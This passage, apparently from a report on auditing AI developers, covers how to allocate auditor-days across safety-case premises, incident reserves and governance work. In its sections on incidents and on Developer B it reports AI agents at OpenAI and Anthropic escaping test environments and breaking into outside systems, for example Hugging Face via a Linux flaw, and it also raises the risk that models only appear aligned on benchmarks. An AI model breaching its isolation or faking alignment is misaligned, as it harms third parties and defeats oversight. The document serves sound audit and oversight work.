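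Suppose one premise is completely wrong. If the safeguards never work, the risk doubles to 1 in 1,000. If the model is fully capable of the plan, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 40. The argument depends most on its smallest probability, because replacing that one with certainty raises the risk the most. An auditor with limited time should examine that probability most closely, unless it is unlikely to be wrong or there is no good way to check it.

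In this example the auditor should also worry about alignment, since the risk would be twenty times as high if the model were certain to be misaligned. But extra days spent on alignment would achieve less because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks. An auditor could still check the factual parts of the case, such as whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

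Following the premise would have helped auditors in the cases. At OpenAI, they would have tested the isolation that the cyber tests relied on, and at Equifax's UK subsidiary, they would have read the reports behind the parent company's certificates.

The weakness is that the company usually writes the argument and can leave out an embarrassing way for harm to happen. An auditor who checks every premise may never notice the omission. Auditors should therefore list the ways things could go wrong before reading the company's list. The seventh claim in Anthropic's report is that it has considered enough of them, which a reviewer can at least dispute.

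More evidence does not always settle a premise. In its high-access work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. When that happens, the auditor should report the range of views and spend the remaining days elsewhere.

### Keep time for incidents and repairs

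If all 680 days in the audit budget are assigned in January, no auditors will be free to review an incident later in the year. An ad hoc review by two auditors over seven weeks uses 70 days, so two incidents a year would take 140. Checking the repairs for ten serious findings, at three days each, would take another 30. Together, these would use 170 days, a quarter of the budget.

That reserve will sometimes be too small. If a company averages two serious incidents a year, and they occur independently, it will have three or more in about one year out of three. The audit team could arrange in advance for outside specialists to help in those years. In a quiet year, it could use the surplus for unannounced checks, which would also remove the temptation to treat the reserve as spare capacity.

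OpenAI's experience shows how early follow-up might help. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the company as saying that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". An auditor free to start in late May, when OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the open internet, could have asked what else the agents could reach. METR's four-company assessment addressed the right subject, but its window had closed about ten weeks earlier, on 16 March.

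Auditors should follow up on the cause of an incident as well as the incident itself. Anthropic found that all four cases in which its models had entered real systems occurred in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Auditors should check whether Anthropic has disconnected those tests from the internet, but it is more useful to ask what else the partner built and whether Anthropic checked any supplier's test environment before running models in it.

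A large reserve takes time from planned work that might prevent incidents. A company with few open findings and a good record could reasonably hold back 15 per cent. One that has just had a serious incident, or has never tested its earlier repairs, probably needs more than 25 per cent.

### Two developers with the same stated risk

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, both put their risk at 1 in 2,000. Developer A argues that its models cannot do much harm, while Developer B has more capable models and relies on strong safeguards. Each has 680 auditor-days and holds 170 in reserve.

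| Illustrative figures | Developer A: limited capability | Developer B: strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it could carry out the plan | 2% | 40% |
| Chance that the safeguards miss the plan | 50% | 2.5% |
| Stated risk | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Risk if the capability premise is completely wrong | 1 in 40 | 1 in 800 |
| Risk if the safeguards never work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
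| Model-level days | 290 | 140 |
| System-level days | 120 | 270 |
| Governance-level days | 100 | 100 |
| Reserve | 170 | 170 |

At Developer A, auditors should spend most of their model-level time trying to disprove the company's claims. They should be able to train the model as well as prompt it, and should test the most capable internal version, which may be months ahead of the product. They should repeat this work whenever a new model arrives rather than every quarter.

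Developer A's present argument depends little on its safeguards, but they still get 120 days because that argument will stop holding. The auditors can find out which safeguards the company would need next and whether they already work. The governance work should establish who decides that the capability limit no longer holds. A company can cross an early warning threshold while risk is still low, as METR thought plausible at Anthropic, so an auditor would ask what Developer A's staff must do at that point, by what date, and whether anyone can postpone the response because the evidence is uncertain.

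At Developer B, the auditors need to do enough model-level work to produce strong attacks, which they then use to test the safeguards. The system-level work should cover whether the safeguards run everywhere, how quickly staff respond and who can turn a safeguard off. It should also cover the security of the weights, since the 2.5 per cent figure would not apply to a stolen copy.

Developer B's argument also stops applying whenever the developer switches off the safeguards, as companies routinely do to measure a model's capabilities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of this kind, and Anthropic's models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in all four of its incidents. Developer B would need a separate safety case for such tests, based on isolation and close supervision, and its auditors should examine that case first. An audit of the public product could confirm every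 figure in the table without covering these tests.

An audit plan should change when the argument behind it changes. If Developer A's next model can carry out long projects alone, the company will in effect be in Developer B's position, but without the safeguards. Waiting for the next annual plan would leave 290 days assigned to a premise that is no longer credible.

### Whether to begin with governance

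A company with no audit programme cannot start all of this at once. Governance is the obvious place to begin because it takes 40 of the 240 days in the annual schedule, and experienced auditors can do much of the work without waiting for scarce AI specialists. The findings may also stay valid for longer.

A better reason is that governance work can help technical auditors decide what to examine. In a few weeks, an auditor could obtain a list of all models in use, the incident log, the open findings from earlier audits and the names of the people who can stop a test or release. Without the list of models, a technical team might spend months auditing the wrong model.

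But a company that starts with governance may be tempted to stop there, because it can then announce an independent audit without letting anyone test its models or systems. Its documents may also describe better governance than it practises, as they did at Equifax's UK subsidiary. It is doubtful that a governance audit would stay cheap once it covers how people actually make decisions. And if a dangerous model is weeks from release, a month spent on organisation charts takes up time needed to test the model.

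The strong objections to a governance audit that ends in a favourable verdict apply much less to a short audit that produces an inventory. A sensible programme could begin with about 20 days on the lists and logs, with no public conclusion. The auditors would then quickly check the systems, for example by comparing agent runs with monitored runs and planting a test incident.

They should also trace the latest critical software warning to every affected machine. This matters as much at an AI developer as it did at Equifax. Axios reports that on the day OpenAI's agents broke into the company's infrastructure, they had identified a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine beneath their test environment.

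Long technical audits would come next, starting with the premise on which the company's argument most depends. Once the auditors have their own test results, they can return to governance and follow one release decision from the engineers' data to the final signature. They would then know whether the leaders received an accurate account, which they could not have learned from documents alone. If a release is imminent and the model may be near a danger threshold, the technical tests should start on the first day, with the inventory running alongside them.

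Staffing can change as coverage grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024, according to Gomez and colleagues. An AI developer could also start quickly by hiring a firm, but outsiders might not see its most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the head of audit inside the company and bringing in specialists, so that internal auditors can examine what the company will not share with outsiders. Staff who move into the audit team from safety or engineering should not audit controls they recently designed.

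After the first year, different parts of the programme can follow different schedules. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews for governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by releases and serious incidents, and continuous automatic checks for settings that change often. The automatic checks need an owner outside the team that runs the safeguards, and the auditor should occasionally break a setting on purpose to see whether it triggers an alert.
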